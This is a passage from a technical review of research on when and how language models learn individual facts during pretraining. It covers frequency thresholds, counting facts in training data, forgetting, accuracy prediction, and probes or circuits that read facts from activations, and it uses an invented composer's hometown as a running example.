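Zucchet and colleagues' models were trained only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with ordinary web text, which competes with them for the model's capacity. They found sharp thresholds in both the share of biographies and the size of the model.

A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to improve steadily only when they made up more than 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, got almost nothing right when biographies made up 30% of the text, but got 80% right when they made up 40%. The thresholds also appear in the loss, so they are not artefacts of scoring exact answers.

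Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by limited capacity. A model that minimises its average loss should use each bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. If biographies make up a share r of the text and each fact has a probability p of coming up within them, a bit spent on facts saves r × p. A bit spent on web text saves (1 − r) × w, where w is the remaining benefit of learning web text better. The model should therefore start storing facts only when

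r × p > (1 − r) × w

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so w is smaller and facts become worth storing sooner. When all the facts are equally frequent, they become worth storing at the same point, which produces the jump.

The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls with its size M as 1/M^(α+1), where α now describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α + 1 at 1.283 from the web text and measured 1.152 for the biographies. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also found, as expected, that larger models within each of three released families (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) had generally learned facts about less popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

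A model can therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. Gu and colleagues kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies but gave them the same share of the text, and accuracy over all 1.28 million rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy was near zero.

These thresholds separate training runs with different settings, so they don't mark a moment within one run when a model suddenly learns its facts. But they do affect how long learning takes. When biographies made up a large share of the training data, halving that share roughly doubled the number of steps the 70-million-parameter model needed, much as Zucchet and colleagues' plateau grew with the number of people. Below a share of about 40%, the number of steps grew much faster. The plateau's near-linear growth with the number of people may therefore not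 hold when other text competes for the model's capacity.

Forgetting between exposures is probably not the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the text. The model trained on each biography about 3,000 times, or once every 170 million tokens on average, and still learned almost none of them. Chang and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model would take at least 72 billion tokens of further training to lose what it gained from its exposures. The smaller model would have to forget hundreds of times faster for forgetting alone to explain the failure, which is possible but seems unlikely.

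Gu and colleagues expect the thresholds to be less visible in ordinary training data, because facts there differ in frequency and difficulty and so cross their thresholds at different times. For a single fact, there should still be a frequency below which a model of a given size won't learn it.

### Looking for the plateau in natural text

Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that similar plateaus occur in models trained on natural text, and there is little direct evidence. In one of the closest tests, *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and traced which attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) contributed to each answer. Between steps 5,000 and 200,000, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. Heads that contributed to many kinds of words appeared first,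 and the number that helped only with the answers to particular facts rose from 11 to 99.

This order resembles the one in the biography experiments, where general patterns came before individual facts. But the earliest checkpoint came after 20 billion tokens of training. By step 25,000, the model correctly answered 80% of the questions whose answers were places or similar categories. A plateau for such facts could have ended before the first test.

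Other studies also find little sign of a late plateau. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps as it trained on Wikipedia. The model had already learned some facts by the first test and kept learning and forgetting others until the end, with the largest share learned in the last interval. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained 360-million-parameter models on natural text with invented facts inserted. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, which means that going from 10 to 100 exposures helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Again, this shows gradual learning only on average, not necessarily for each fact.

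The overall loss is unlikely to show a plateau for one kind of fact, because it averages over everything the model is learning. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example from a different task. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters fell below chance at choosing which of two people a sentence should mention next, then improved. Over the same steps, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80.

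Single facts can strengthen gradually even though a plateau ends suddenly, if the plateau determines how much the model learns about a fact from each exposure. Before the model has developed the right attention patterns, the Varnholt sentence mainly teaches it the general form of sentences about hometowns. Afterwards, each exposure strengthens the link between her name and Tromsø, part of that gain fades, and the model's answer changes when Tromsø becomes more probable than Oslo. This would explain why Chang and colleagues found immediate gains from invented passages even at their earliest checkpoint. By then the model had trained on 170 billion tokens and had probably long since developed the attention patterns it needed.

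Nobody seems to have tested this combined account directly. It's unclear whether a model trained on natural text goes through one early plateau or a separate one for each kind of relation, and whether an unfamiliar kind of fact could cause a new plateau late in training. A researcher could test this by inserting invented facts from the first training step and checking the model's recall of them every few steps. Some facts would use a common relation, such as a person's hometown, and others a relation that appears nowhere else in the data. If each relation needs its own attention patterns, recall of all the facts with the new relation should stay flat for a while and then start rising at about the same time, even if the model learns hometowns from the first exposure.

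## Which facts are learned early, which late, and which are lost again?

Language models tend to learn facts that appear often in their training text before facts that appear rarely, and they never learn many of the rare ones. Frequency predicts learning well for large groups of facts but much less well for a single fact, partly because it is hard to count how often the training text states a fact, and partly because models learn some rare facts and lose some common ones.

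### Counting a fact that has many wordings

A text can state that gallium melts at 29.8 °C but call gallium "Ga" or "the metal", or give the temperature as 85.6 °F. A search for "gallium" and "29.8 °C" misses all such passages. It may also return passages that contain both terms but don't state the fact, such as a report of an experiment with gallium in a room at 29.8 °C.

Most researchers settle for counting the passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for several large training datasets, using software that recognises names of people, places and things. They then checked 300 of the documents the software had matched to trivia questions. 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Such a count may therefore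 be about three times the number of documents that state the fact.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, added a check by a language model. They searched 97 million web pages for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, and found the right words in a relevant-looking page for 73.9% of the questions. After the model read the passages and rejected coincidental matches, 66.2% of the questions remained. One rejected passage, about musicians from Iceland, mentioned Rihanna, the listed answer to a question about a Justin Bieber song.

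Even rough counts are related to what a model knows. Gu, Jedidi and Lin tested small models trained only on those pages. The larger ones, with about 2 billion parameters, were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. The smallest, with 561 million parameters, answered less than 1% of the questions correctly by exact match, so frequency made no visible difference to its accuracy. When the search had found no supporting page, one of the larger models answered only 0.8% of the questions correctly.

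### Tracing each fact to its training steps

Searching batch records such as Pythia's for a name shows when a model trained on it, but misses passages that refer to the subject in other words. *LMEnt* addresses this for English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens cut into 10.5 million chunks, by labelling every person, place or thing that each chunk mentions. The labels come from Wikipedia's own links, a program that matches names to database entries, and a program that works out what words like "she" and "the team" refer to. In an article about the American footballer Josh Allen, *LMEnt* labels "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team" as his football team, but labels "Buffalo" in a sentence about a local company as the city.

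Each chunk belongs to a known batch, so if the corpus mentioned Ilse Varnholt, a search for her and Tromsø would also find the training steps where she appears only as "the composer".

The developers trained 12 models on this text, in three sizes from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, with one, two, four or six passes through the corpus. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for about 4,000 checkpoints in all.

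They compared their labels with ordinary text search on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved chunk mentioned the right entity. The labels found more correct chunks than text search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of search. At least 97% of the chunks retrieved with the labels were correct, however many they requested. As the number of results grew, this figure fell to 84% for a search by exact name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included nicknames, since a nickname like "Buffalo" also matches the city and the animal.

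These figures are for entities, not for facts. A chunk that does mention both Varnholt and Tromsø might do so only because she once gave a concert there. LMEnt therefore removes much of the error in finding names, but not the error that Kandpal and colleagues measured, where a passage contains both names without stating the fact.

### Late gains and losses

The developers tested the billion-parameter model on PopQA, a set of questions about 11,000 entities of varying fame. The number of chunks that mention both subject and answer predicted the model's accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. This was also true of three models trained on much broader text.

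They then divided training into intervals of 20,000 steps and compared the model's answers at the start and end of each interval for the facts that appeared in it. A fact counted as learned if the model went from failing every question about it to passing at least one, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in one to ten chunks, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

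A model can forget more common facts than rare ones because it knows more common facts to begin with. Suppose it knows 60 out of 100 common facts and forgets five, and knows six out of 100 rare facts and forgets three. The rate of forgetting, measured over all 100 facts in each group, is higher for the common facts (5% against 3%), even though the model has lost only one in 12 of the common facts it knew and half of the rare ones.

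More surprisingly, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. A low rate slows learning, but it also slows forgetting, which may matter more near the end. The appendix names the version of the model that made six passes through the text. If the main results come from that version too, it had already trained on most of these facts several times, and a small gain could have been enough for many of them to count as learned. The timing also differed between relations. The model learned most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but most facts about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

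Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found less change late in training. They trained eight models with roughly 200 to 400 million parameters on Wikipedia, tested them at 42 checkpoints, and grouped the facts by how often each had appeared so far. Within the groups of rarer facts, accuracy settled early. The models were about as likely to know a fact that had appeared ten times by the middle of training as one that had appeared ten times by the end.

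Both results can be true. A fact moves into higher groups as it appears more often, so a model can keep learning facts until the end of training even if the accuracy of every group stays the same. But that doesn't explain why the last interval should be the best. The two studies also used different tests and models.

How a text refers to a fact's subject and answer may also matter. Among facts in more than ten chunks, those that LMEnt's model answered correctly had a slightly larger share of training steps in which the text named both explicitly, and the gap was wider for facts in more than 1,000 chunks. This is only a correlation, and articles that use full names may also state facts more plainly. LMEnt suggests testing the effect by replacing words like "he" with names and retraining.

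Some answers changed between right and wrong several times. The developers counted these changes over six checkpoints, 100,000 steps apart, and then tested how easily a false statement in the prompt could override each fact. For example, they had the model complete "The capital of France is" after the statement "The capital of France is Rome". The more often an answer had changed during training, the more likely the finished model was to give the false answer. Facts whose answers changed often were probably close to the point where a rival answer takes over, so a small change in the parameters or the prompt could change the answer. The analysis left out facts whose answers never changed, so it doesn't show how common these changes are.

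How often an entity appeared in earlier training also affects what a model gains from later training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that accuracy rose early and later fell for facts about entities that had been common in the original pretraining text. Accuracy hardly improved for facts about rare entities, and some of those facts were never learned by any of the models.

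LMEnt's models are too small, and their training text too uniform, for its percentages to apply directly to large commercial models. The best model answered only 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, although it answered 66% correctly when the subject and answer often appear together. The models were trained on Wikipedia, which rarely contradicts itself and usually names an article's subject at the start, while web text repeats facts in adverts, arguments and jokes. They also had none of the later training stages in which developers often add selected text, which can change how often a fact appears.

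### The long tail, then and now

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues reported that large language models have trouble with facts that appear rarely in their training data. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

Rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also tested whether the number of matching documents affects accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had previously had many matching documents. People who could consult the relevant page did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so those questions were probably not harder.

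Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to do well on rare questions. They also expected moderately larger datasets to help little.

According to *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), Allen-Zhu and Li proposed in 2024 that a model can store two bits of knowledge per parameter if it trains on each piece 1,000 times. Naming one employer out of 500 takes about nine bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters would have room for about 1.5 billion such facts. A model needs the 1,000 exposures to reach that capacity, but it can learn individual facts with fewer. LMEnt's model learned some facts that had appeared in ten chunks or fewer.

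Later results make the quadrillion-parameter estimate look too pessimistic, because factors other than model size also help. In LMEnt's comparison, OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters correctly answered 13.9% of PopQA questions, most of which are about obscure subjects, while the slightly larger but older Pythia model correctly answered 8.7%. OLMo 2 had trained on roughly 13 times as much text.

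It is also unclear which facts benefit most from a larger model. In LMEnt, larger models recalled more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks but hardly more of the rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with larger models doing better on rare facts and no consistent difference on common ones. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the different tests. LMEnt's models had to produce the answer, while those of Christoph and colleagues only had to rank it above a list of alternatives. For a rare fact, a larger model may give the right answer a higher probability, enough to rank it above the alternatives but not enough to produce it. On common facts, the small models already passed the ranking test about 80% to 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

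The counts alone can't show whether a model fails to learn a rare fact because of the learnability threshold or because its limited capacity is more useful for other text.

### Facts whose likelihood changes from year to year

Su and colleagues tried to avoid counting altogether. They used eight models of the same design, each with 4 billion parameters and trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. They reasoned that if the web covers a piece of knowledge about equally every year, all eight models should assign similar probabilities to a sentence about it, whatever wording the pages use.

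For each of their 16,239 questions, which came from six benchmarks, they joined the question to its correct answer and measured the average negative log probability per token under each model. The temporal variability score is

score = standard deviation over the eight models / mean over the eight models

If two questions both have a mean of 2.0 but standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10 respectively, their scores are 0.01 and 0.05, so the second varies more from year to year.

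The researchers divided the questions into thirds by score, keeping the lengths similar, and followed six other models through training. At the earliest checkpoints, these models scored about equally on the most and least variable thirds. By the end, they scored higher on the most variable third than on the least variable in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points after correcting for chance. Accuracy on variable questions also seemed to grow faster late in training, but this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the averages of the four model families.

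Much of the 7.3-point gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. It shrank to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for the mean in the formula, and to 1.4 points when they also adjusted for how well the eight models did on each question. After both adjustments, the variable questions were ahead in only 22 of the 36 combinations. The formula contributes to the gap because dividing by the mean gives a higher score to text that the models already find likely. When Su and colleagues used the standard deviation alone, the variable questions were 2.6 points behind.

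The score doesn't measure how rare a fact is. A fact that is equally rare every year can have a very low score, and a very common one can have a high score if its usual phrasing changes. The probability of a sentence also depends on its style and topic, not just on whether the model has trained on the fact. The year is when a page was collected, so the text from 2024 includes many pages written long before.

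The questions also differ in kind from the facts in the rest of this section. One of the most variable is when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite, and one of the least variable is what changes the speed of a moving object. The study gives some evidence that models improve later in training on knowledge whose presence on the web changes, but a developer can't use it to predict when a model will learn Varnholt's hometown.

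### Predicting the date

Researchers can predict fairly well how many facts of a given frequency a model will know when training ends. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* describes one method, based on three models trained from scratch on 1.5 trillion tokens and a fourth, existing one. It starts with the mutual information between subject s and answer o:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

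P(s, o) is the share of paragraphs that mention both, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that mention each. Suppose that out of a million paragraphs, ten mention Ilse Varnholt, 1,000 mention Tromsø and eight mention both. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 800. If her name were John Smith and appeared in 1,000 paragraphs, with eight still mentioning Tromsø, the fraction would be 8 and I would be about a third as large. The formula predicts that a model will learn the hometown of someone with a distinctive name more easily, even if the text states it just as often.

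The researchers then take the logarithm of I and rescale it to a number m between 0 and 1. They adjust m for model size by calculating m^(1 + 1/Φ), where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. An m of 0.5 becomes 0.27 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 13 billion.

When the researchers grouped 12,468 facts by this score, it explained at least 84% of the variation in the groups' average accuracy. For single facts, the typical error was 21 to 24 percentage points, judging by the mean squared errors they report. If the method predicts that a model will answer correctly half the time, the true figure could easily be 30% or 70%. The error may be even larger for other facts, because the researchers tested the formula on the same facts they fitted it to. The method predicts only how accurate the finished model is on a fact, not when the model learned it.

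The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how uncertain a date would be. For a fact that has appeared x times, the probability that the model ranks the right answer first is

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A larger α means that the model learns from fewer examples. For their best model, α was 0.12, which gives these values:

| Times the fact has appeared | Probability of a right answer |
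|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

The 12% at the top reflects guesses, inferences from other facts and statements that the count missed. The curve is too low for very common facts, since this model got 85% of those with at least 1,024 appearances right. For the rest, it shows how slowly the chance of a correct answer rises, passing 25% after about three appearances and 50% only after about 110.

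If many facts each appeared once every 1,000 steps in a run of 150,000, then by this curve the model would know a quarter of them by step 3,000 and half by step 110,000. It would still not know almost half of them when training ended. A forecast for any one of these facts would have to cover nearly the whole run and allow for the model never learning it. A developer who knows the order of the training text can narrow the forecast a little by largely ruling out the steps before the fact first appears.

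Broader abilities are easier to put in order than single facts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that different models acquire a set of simple skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and usually learn the parts of a combined task before the whole. But models practice basic skills on ordinary text all the time, whereas learning a single fact depends on a few passages and where they fall in the training data.

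Rare technical facts are among the hardest facts for which to predict whether and when a model will learn them. They may use precise and unusual terms, which should make them easier to learn than their frequency suggests, but symbols, abbreviations and different units make them harder to count. The studies here mostly tested encyclopaedic facts or general science, so nobody knows how well their results apply to technical facts. If LMEnt's rate for rare facts did apply, a developer with a list of 100 such facts could expect the model to learn roughly eight, without knowing which ones or when. A larger model would probably learn more.

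The estimate would also change with the data. Kandpal and colleagues found that the relative frequency of trivia facts was similar across five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a developer could use public text to roughly estimate how common a fact is. But a few textbooks added later in training could multiply the appearances of a technical fact that is rare on the web. Failing a test of a fact halfway through pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the finished model won't know it.

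## Can internal probes see a fact before the model states it?

An internal probe can find information that a language model leaves out of its answers, but none of the studies reported here shows that probes reliably detect individual facts earlier in training than questioning the model does. In some studies, internal changes came before better answers, but these changes concerned whole relations or large groups of facts. In other cases, the answers improved first.

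### Why one fact is not enough to fit a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a checkpoint contains the fact that Ilse Varnholt's hometown is Tromsø. A classifier trained on that fact alone would be useless, because it could learn to output "Tromsø" whatever the activations contain. The researcher has to train the probe on other facts and then apply it to Varnholt. For example, they can train it to predict other people's hometowns from the model's activations, or to tell true statements from false ones and then test it on "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Tromsø."

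This works only if the model represents Varnholt's hometown in much the same way as the other facts. Otherwise, the probe will fail even though the information is there.

### The linear relation map

The linear map that Hernandez and colleagues used has the form

object ≈ W · subject + b

Here "subject" is the list of activations at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer. "Object" is the list of activations in the last layer at the position where the model predicts the answer. W is a grid of numbers that multiplies the first list, and b is a list of numbers to add. To test whether a checkpoint has Varnholt's hometown, a researcher would do the following:

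1. Choose eight other people. For each one, have the model complete a sentence about their hometown after a few examples about yet other people, and record the subject activations s and object activations o.
2. For each person, calculate how much every number in o would change if each number in s increased slightly. This gives a grid of rates of change, J.
3. Average over the eight people, so that W is the mean of J and b is the mean of o − J · s.
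4. Run a sentence about Varnholt, record her subject activations, calculate W · s + b, and pass the result through the model's output layer. The fact passes if Tromsø comes out as the most likely token.

For example, if each list had only two activations, Varnholt's s were (1, 2), W had the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and b were (0, −1), the last step would give (2, 2). The output layer scores each town by multiplying these two numbers by the town's corresponding numbers and adding the products. With (1, 2) for Tromsø and (2, 0.5) for Oslo, the scores are 6 and 5, so Tromsø passes.

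Steps 2 and 3 only approximate the model's own calculation, so they don't use the eight people's correct hometowns. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the map worked about as well when it was fitted on examples the model got wrong. This makes the method suitable for early checkpoints, which get most answers wrong.

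The usual score for such a map, though, is faithfulness, which measures whether the map gives the same answer as the model, so it can't reveal a fact before the model states it. If the model wrongly answers "Oslo", a faithful map will also give "Oslo". To look for early signs of a fact, a researcher has to compare the map's output with the correct answer instead.

### Ruling out guesses and memorised labels

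A probe's score means little without a comparison. If most people in the researcher's list grew up in Oslo, a probe that always answers "Oslo" will usually be right. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compared the score for each relation with random guessing. Merullo and colleagues dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

Classifiers can also learn answers from their own training labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that is meant to read a word's grammatical role from the activations, but may simply learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb". This works even if the activations contain nothing about grammar, because they reveal which word the model is processing. Similarly, a classifier trained on Varnholt's name with the label "Tromsø" could give the right answer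 at any checkpoint, including one from before the model trained on any text about her.

Large probes can memorise labels most easily, but even a linear classifier can memorise many. With 4,096 activations as input, a typical number for a model with 7 billion parameters, it can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed measuring this by giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels:

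selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its accuracy may come from memorising. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applied a similar check to geographical facts by shuffling the correct answers and retraining the probe ten times.

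*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to be careful with this measure. One of its probes had an accuracy of 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity relies on the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. That assumption fails if each label depends only on the word and the activations identify the word, because they then contain everything a probe needs to predict the label.

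For held-out facts, random labels are an even weaker check. No probe can predict a random hometown for a person it never trained on, so the control score will be close to chance and almost any real score will look good by comparison. But a probe could connect Varnholt with Tromsø just by learning that people with Scandinavian names tend to come from Scandinavia.

A better control would shuffle hometowns only among people with similar names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for probes that predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by learning position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only within each position. The real probes still outscored the shuffled-label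 control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Facts can also leak between the training and test sets. In their work on hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the classifier's training set. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Otherwise, a classifier trained on "Who is Tomas Reck married to?" might recognise the couple when tested on the same question about his spouse, Ilse Varnholt.

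### A new probe for each checkpoint?

Training changes how a model represents information, so a probe that works on one checkpoint may not work on another. A probe fitted to the final model may miss a fact that an earlier checkpoint represents differently. A researcher would then conclude that the model learned the fact later than it did.

Fitting a new probe to every checkpoint avoids this but makes the result harder to interpret. If the map first gives Tromsø at step 60,000, the model may have just learned about Varnholt, or it may have started to represent hometowns more consistently, which would make W more accurate for everyone. Merullo and colleagues fitted new maps at each checkpoint but kept the same eight examples for each relation, so differences between checkpoints couldn't come from the choice of examples.

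A researcher could also tell the two explanations apart by testing the map on people whose hometowns the model already knew at step 20,000. If the map also works better for them at step 60,000, the map itself has probably improved. If it works better only for Varnholt, the model has probably learned something about her.

### When linear maps start to work

Merullo and colleagues studied when such maps form during pretraining. They fitted maps for 24 relations, such as countries and their capitals, at eight checkpoints of two OLMo models, covering 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. They also tested the finished GPT-J. To relate the results to the training data, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the same stretch of text. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names took 900 processors about a day.

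The researchers used each map in reverse to edit a subject's activations so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. Their main score, causality, is the share of these edits that work. They preferred it to faithfulness because an early checkpoint may give the same answer to nearly every question, and a map can match that answer without representing the relation.

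In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the OLMo models, this held regardless of when in training a relation reached the threshold.

These thresholds apply to relations, not to single facts. A relation can average 1,000 occurrences per pair even if one pair in ten appears 10,000 times and the rest never appear. The thresholds also come from a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues did not retrain the models with different frequencies to see whether the maps would change.

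The maps did not consistently form before the model could answer. For dishes and their countries of origin, causality was 65% at a stage when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly, though accuracy caught up later in training. For stars and their constellations, the larger OLMo model answered 84% of the questions correctly, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. In the final model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average.

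The result for dishes is the study's closest thing to an early sign, but it doesn't show that the model had learned where particular dishes come from. An edit can succeed if the model represents countries of origin consistently, even if it hasn't linked each dish to the right country. The length of the lead is also uncertain, because the larger model's checkpoints were 15,000 to 159,000 steps apart.

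The result for stars matters more when looking for rare facts. A model may answer questions about a rare relation well before a linear map can represent it, and for some relations the map may never work. Hernandez and colleagues found that no linear method matched GPT-J's answers about company CEOs more than 6% of the time, although the model correctly named 69 of them.

The maps do provide some information about a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues used them to estimate how often a name appeared in that data, and about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true number. Estimates based only on the model's answers and probabilities were that close about 30 percentage points less often. Estimating how often a subject and object appeared together, which is what matters for a fact, was much harder, and the results were barely better than always guessing the average.

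Estimates from single examples could also be far off. The name "Princess Diana" appeared about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 times from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

### Components that change their roles

Researchers can also look at which parts of the model contribute to an answer. Hakimi and colleagues did this in an OLMo model. They started from the token the model predicted and traced back through the network, keeping only connections that contributed more than a set amount.

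The attention heads that helped only with the answers to particular facts, where one might look first for a new fact, were the least stable group. Between steps 100,000 and 200,000, Hakimi and colleagues counted more than 400 changes from this role to inactivity and more than 400 in the other direction. The set of such heads at step 200,000 had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the final model, about 450,000 steps later, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical. With so long a gap, the overlap doesn't show how quickly the heads changed, but a head that contributes to a fact at one checkpoint may well not do so later.

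The feed-forward layers changed less. All 32 contributed to answers throughout training, most of them in a general role. Many took on a role specific to one relation around steps 35,000 to 40,000, as the model's accuracy passed 80%. That change did not clearly precede the improvement in answers. Hakimi and colleagues point out that they treated each layer as a single unit, so a layer may look general even if some of its neurons serve only a few facts.

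This method starts from the answer the model gives, so it isn't suited to finding a fact before the model states it. If the model predicts Oslo, the method traces how it arrived at Oslo. The earliest sign of a fact in the study came from the model's output. For questions about authors, company CEOs and film directors, the correct name was often among the ten most likely answers before it ranked first.

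### Circuits that form before recall improves

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, by Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), provides the clearest case of an internal change that came before the model stated the facts. They continued pretraining four models, with 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on biographies with invented details. The text covered 50,000 people, each appearing between one and 27 times, and the models made several passes through it.

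The researchers searched for circuits throughout training. A circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can reproduce most of the model's performance on a task. They scored each connection by how much it affected the correct answer and kept the highest-scoring ones. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, they kept 8,000 of 32,491 connections. They required each circuit to achieve over 70% of the whole model's performance.

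They measured how much a circuit relied on its most important connections by rescaling the scores to sum to 1 and calculating the entropy, using the same formula that Kim and colleagues applied to feed-forward layers. The entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came after seven of 25 passes in GPT-2 Small, four of 15 in GPT-2 Medium, and the first pass in the two largest models.

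In the GPT-2 models, attention heads that move information from the subject to the position of the answer developed before this turning point. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers also took the sets of connections from four checkpoints and tested each set throughout training. All of them improved at recalling facts only after the turning point, and the sets taken after it ended up performing 54% better on average than those taken before.

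A developer watching GPT-2 Small could therefore have seen the circuit form over several passes before recall improved much. But this would have shown only that the model was becoming able to recall facts of this kind, not which facts it had learned. The researchers found each circuit using 300 examples, and they needed the correct answers to do it. Circuits found using people who appeared only once also worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits found using the frequently mentioned people themselves. The circuits seem to support recall in general, much like the attention patterns that form during Zucchet and colleagues' plateau, so once they exist, they can't provide a separate warning for each new fact.

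Ou and colleagues also used a simpler method that requires no fitting. They passed activations from intermediate layers through the model's output layer and checked how highly the correct answer ranked. A researcher could do this for Varnholt without data about anyone else. In GPT-2 Small, however, the correct answers ranked low in the middle and later layers until the turning point, and rose only in the phase when recall was also improving.

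### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Gekhman and colleagues, whose classifier could pick out correct answers that the model never produced, provide the strongest evidence that a model can contain a single fact without stating it. One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

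| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing the answer | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

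The model's output strongly favoured BMW. When asked to judge the answers one at a time, the model gave both Volvo Buses and BMW Group a 98% chance of being correct. Only the classifier ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Its ranking is more informative than its score for one statement, because its highest score was below 0.5 and a developer who used it as a true-or-false test would have concluded that "Volvo Buses" was wrong.

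The ranking also helps with another problem, which is that a classifier may learn to detect whether the model is uncertain instead of whether an answer is right. This could happen if the correct answers in its training data came mostly from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on questions the model could answer. They paired the model's usual, correct answer to each question with a wrong one, generated by making the model's choices much more random.

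This may have introduced a different shortcut, because answers from very random sampling may look unusual. The classifier could have partly learned to prefer answers that look normal. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test came from a database, not from the model. To check for this shortcut, a researcher could invent products, assign each one a manufacturer at random, and see how often the classifier ranks that manufacturer first.

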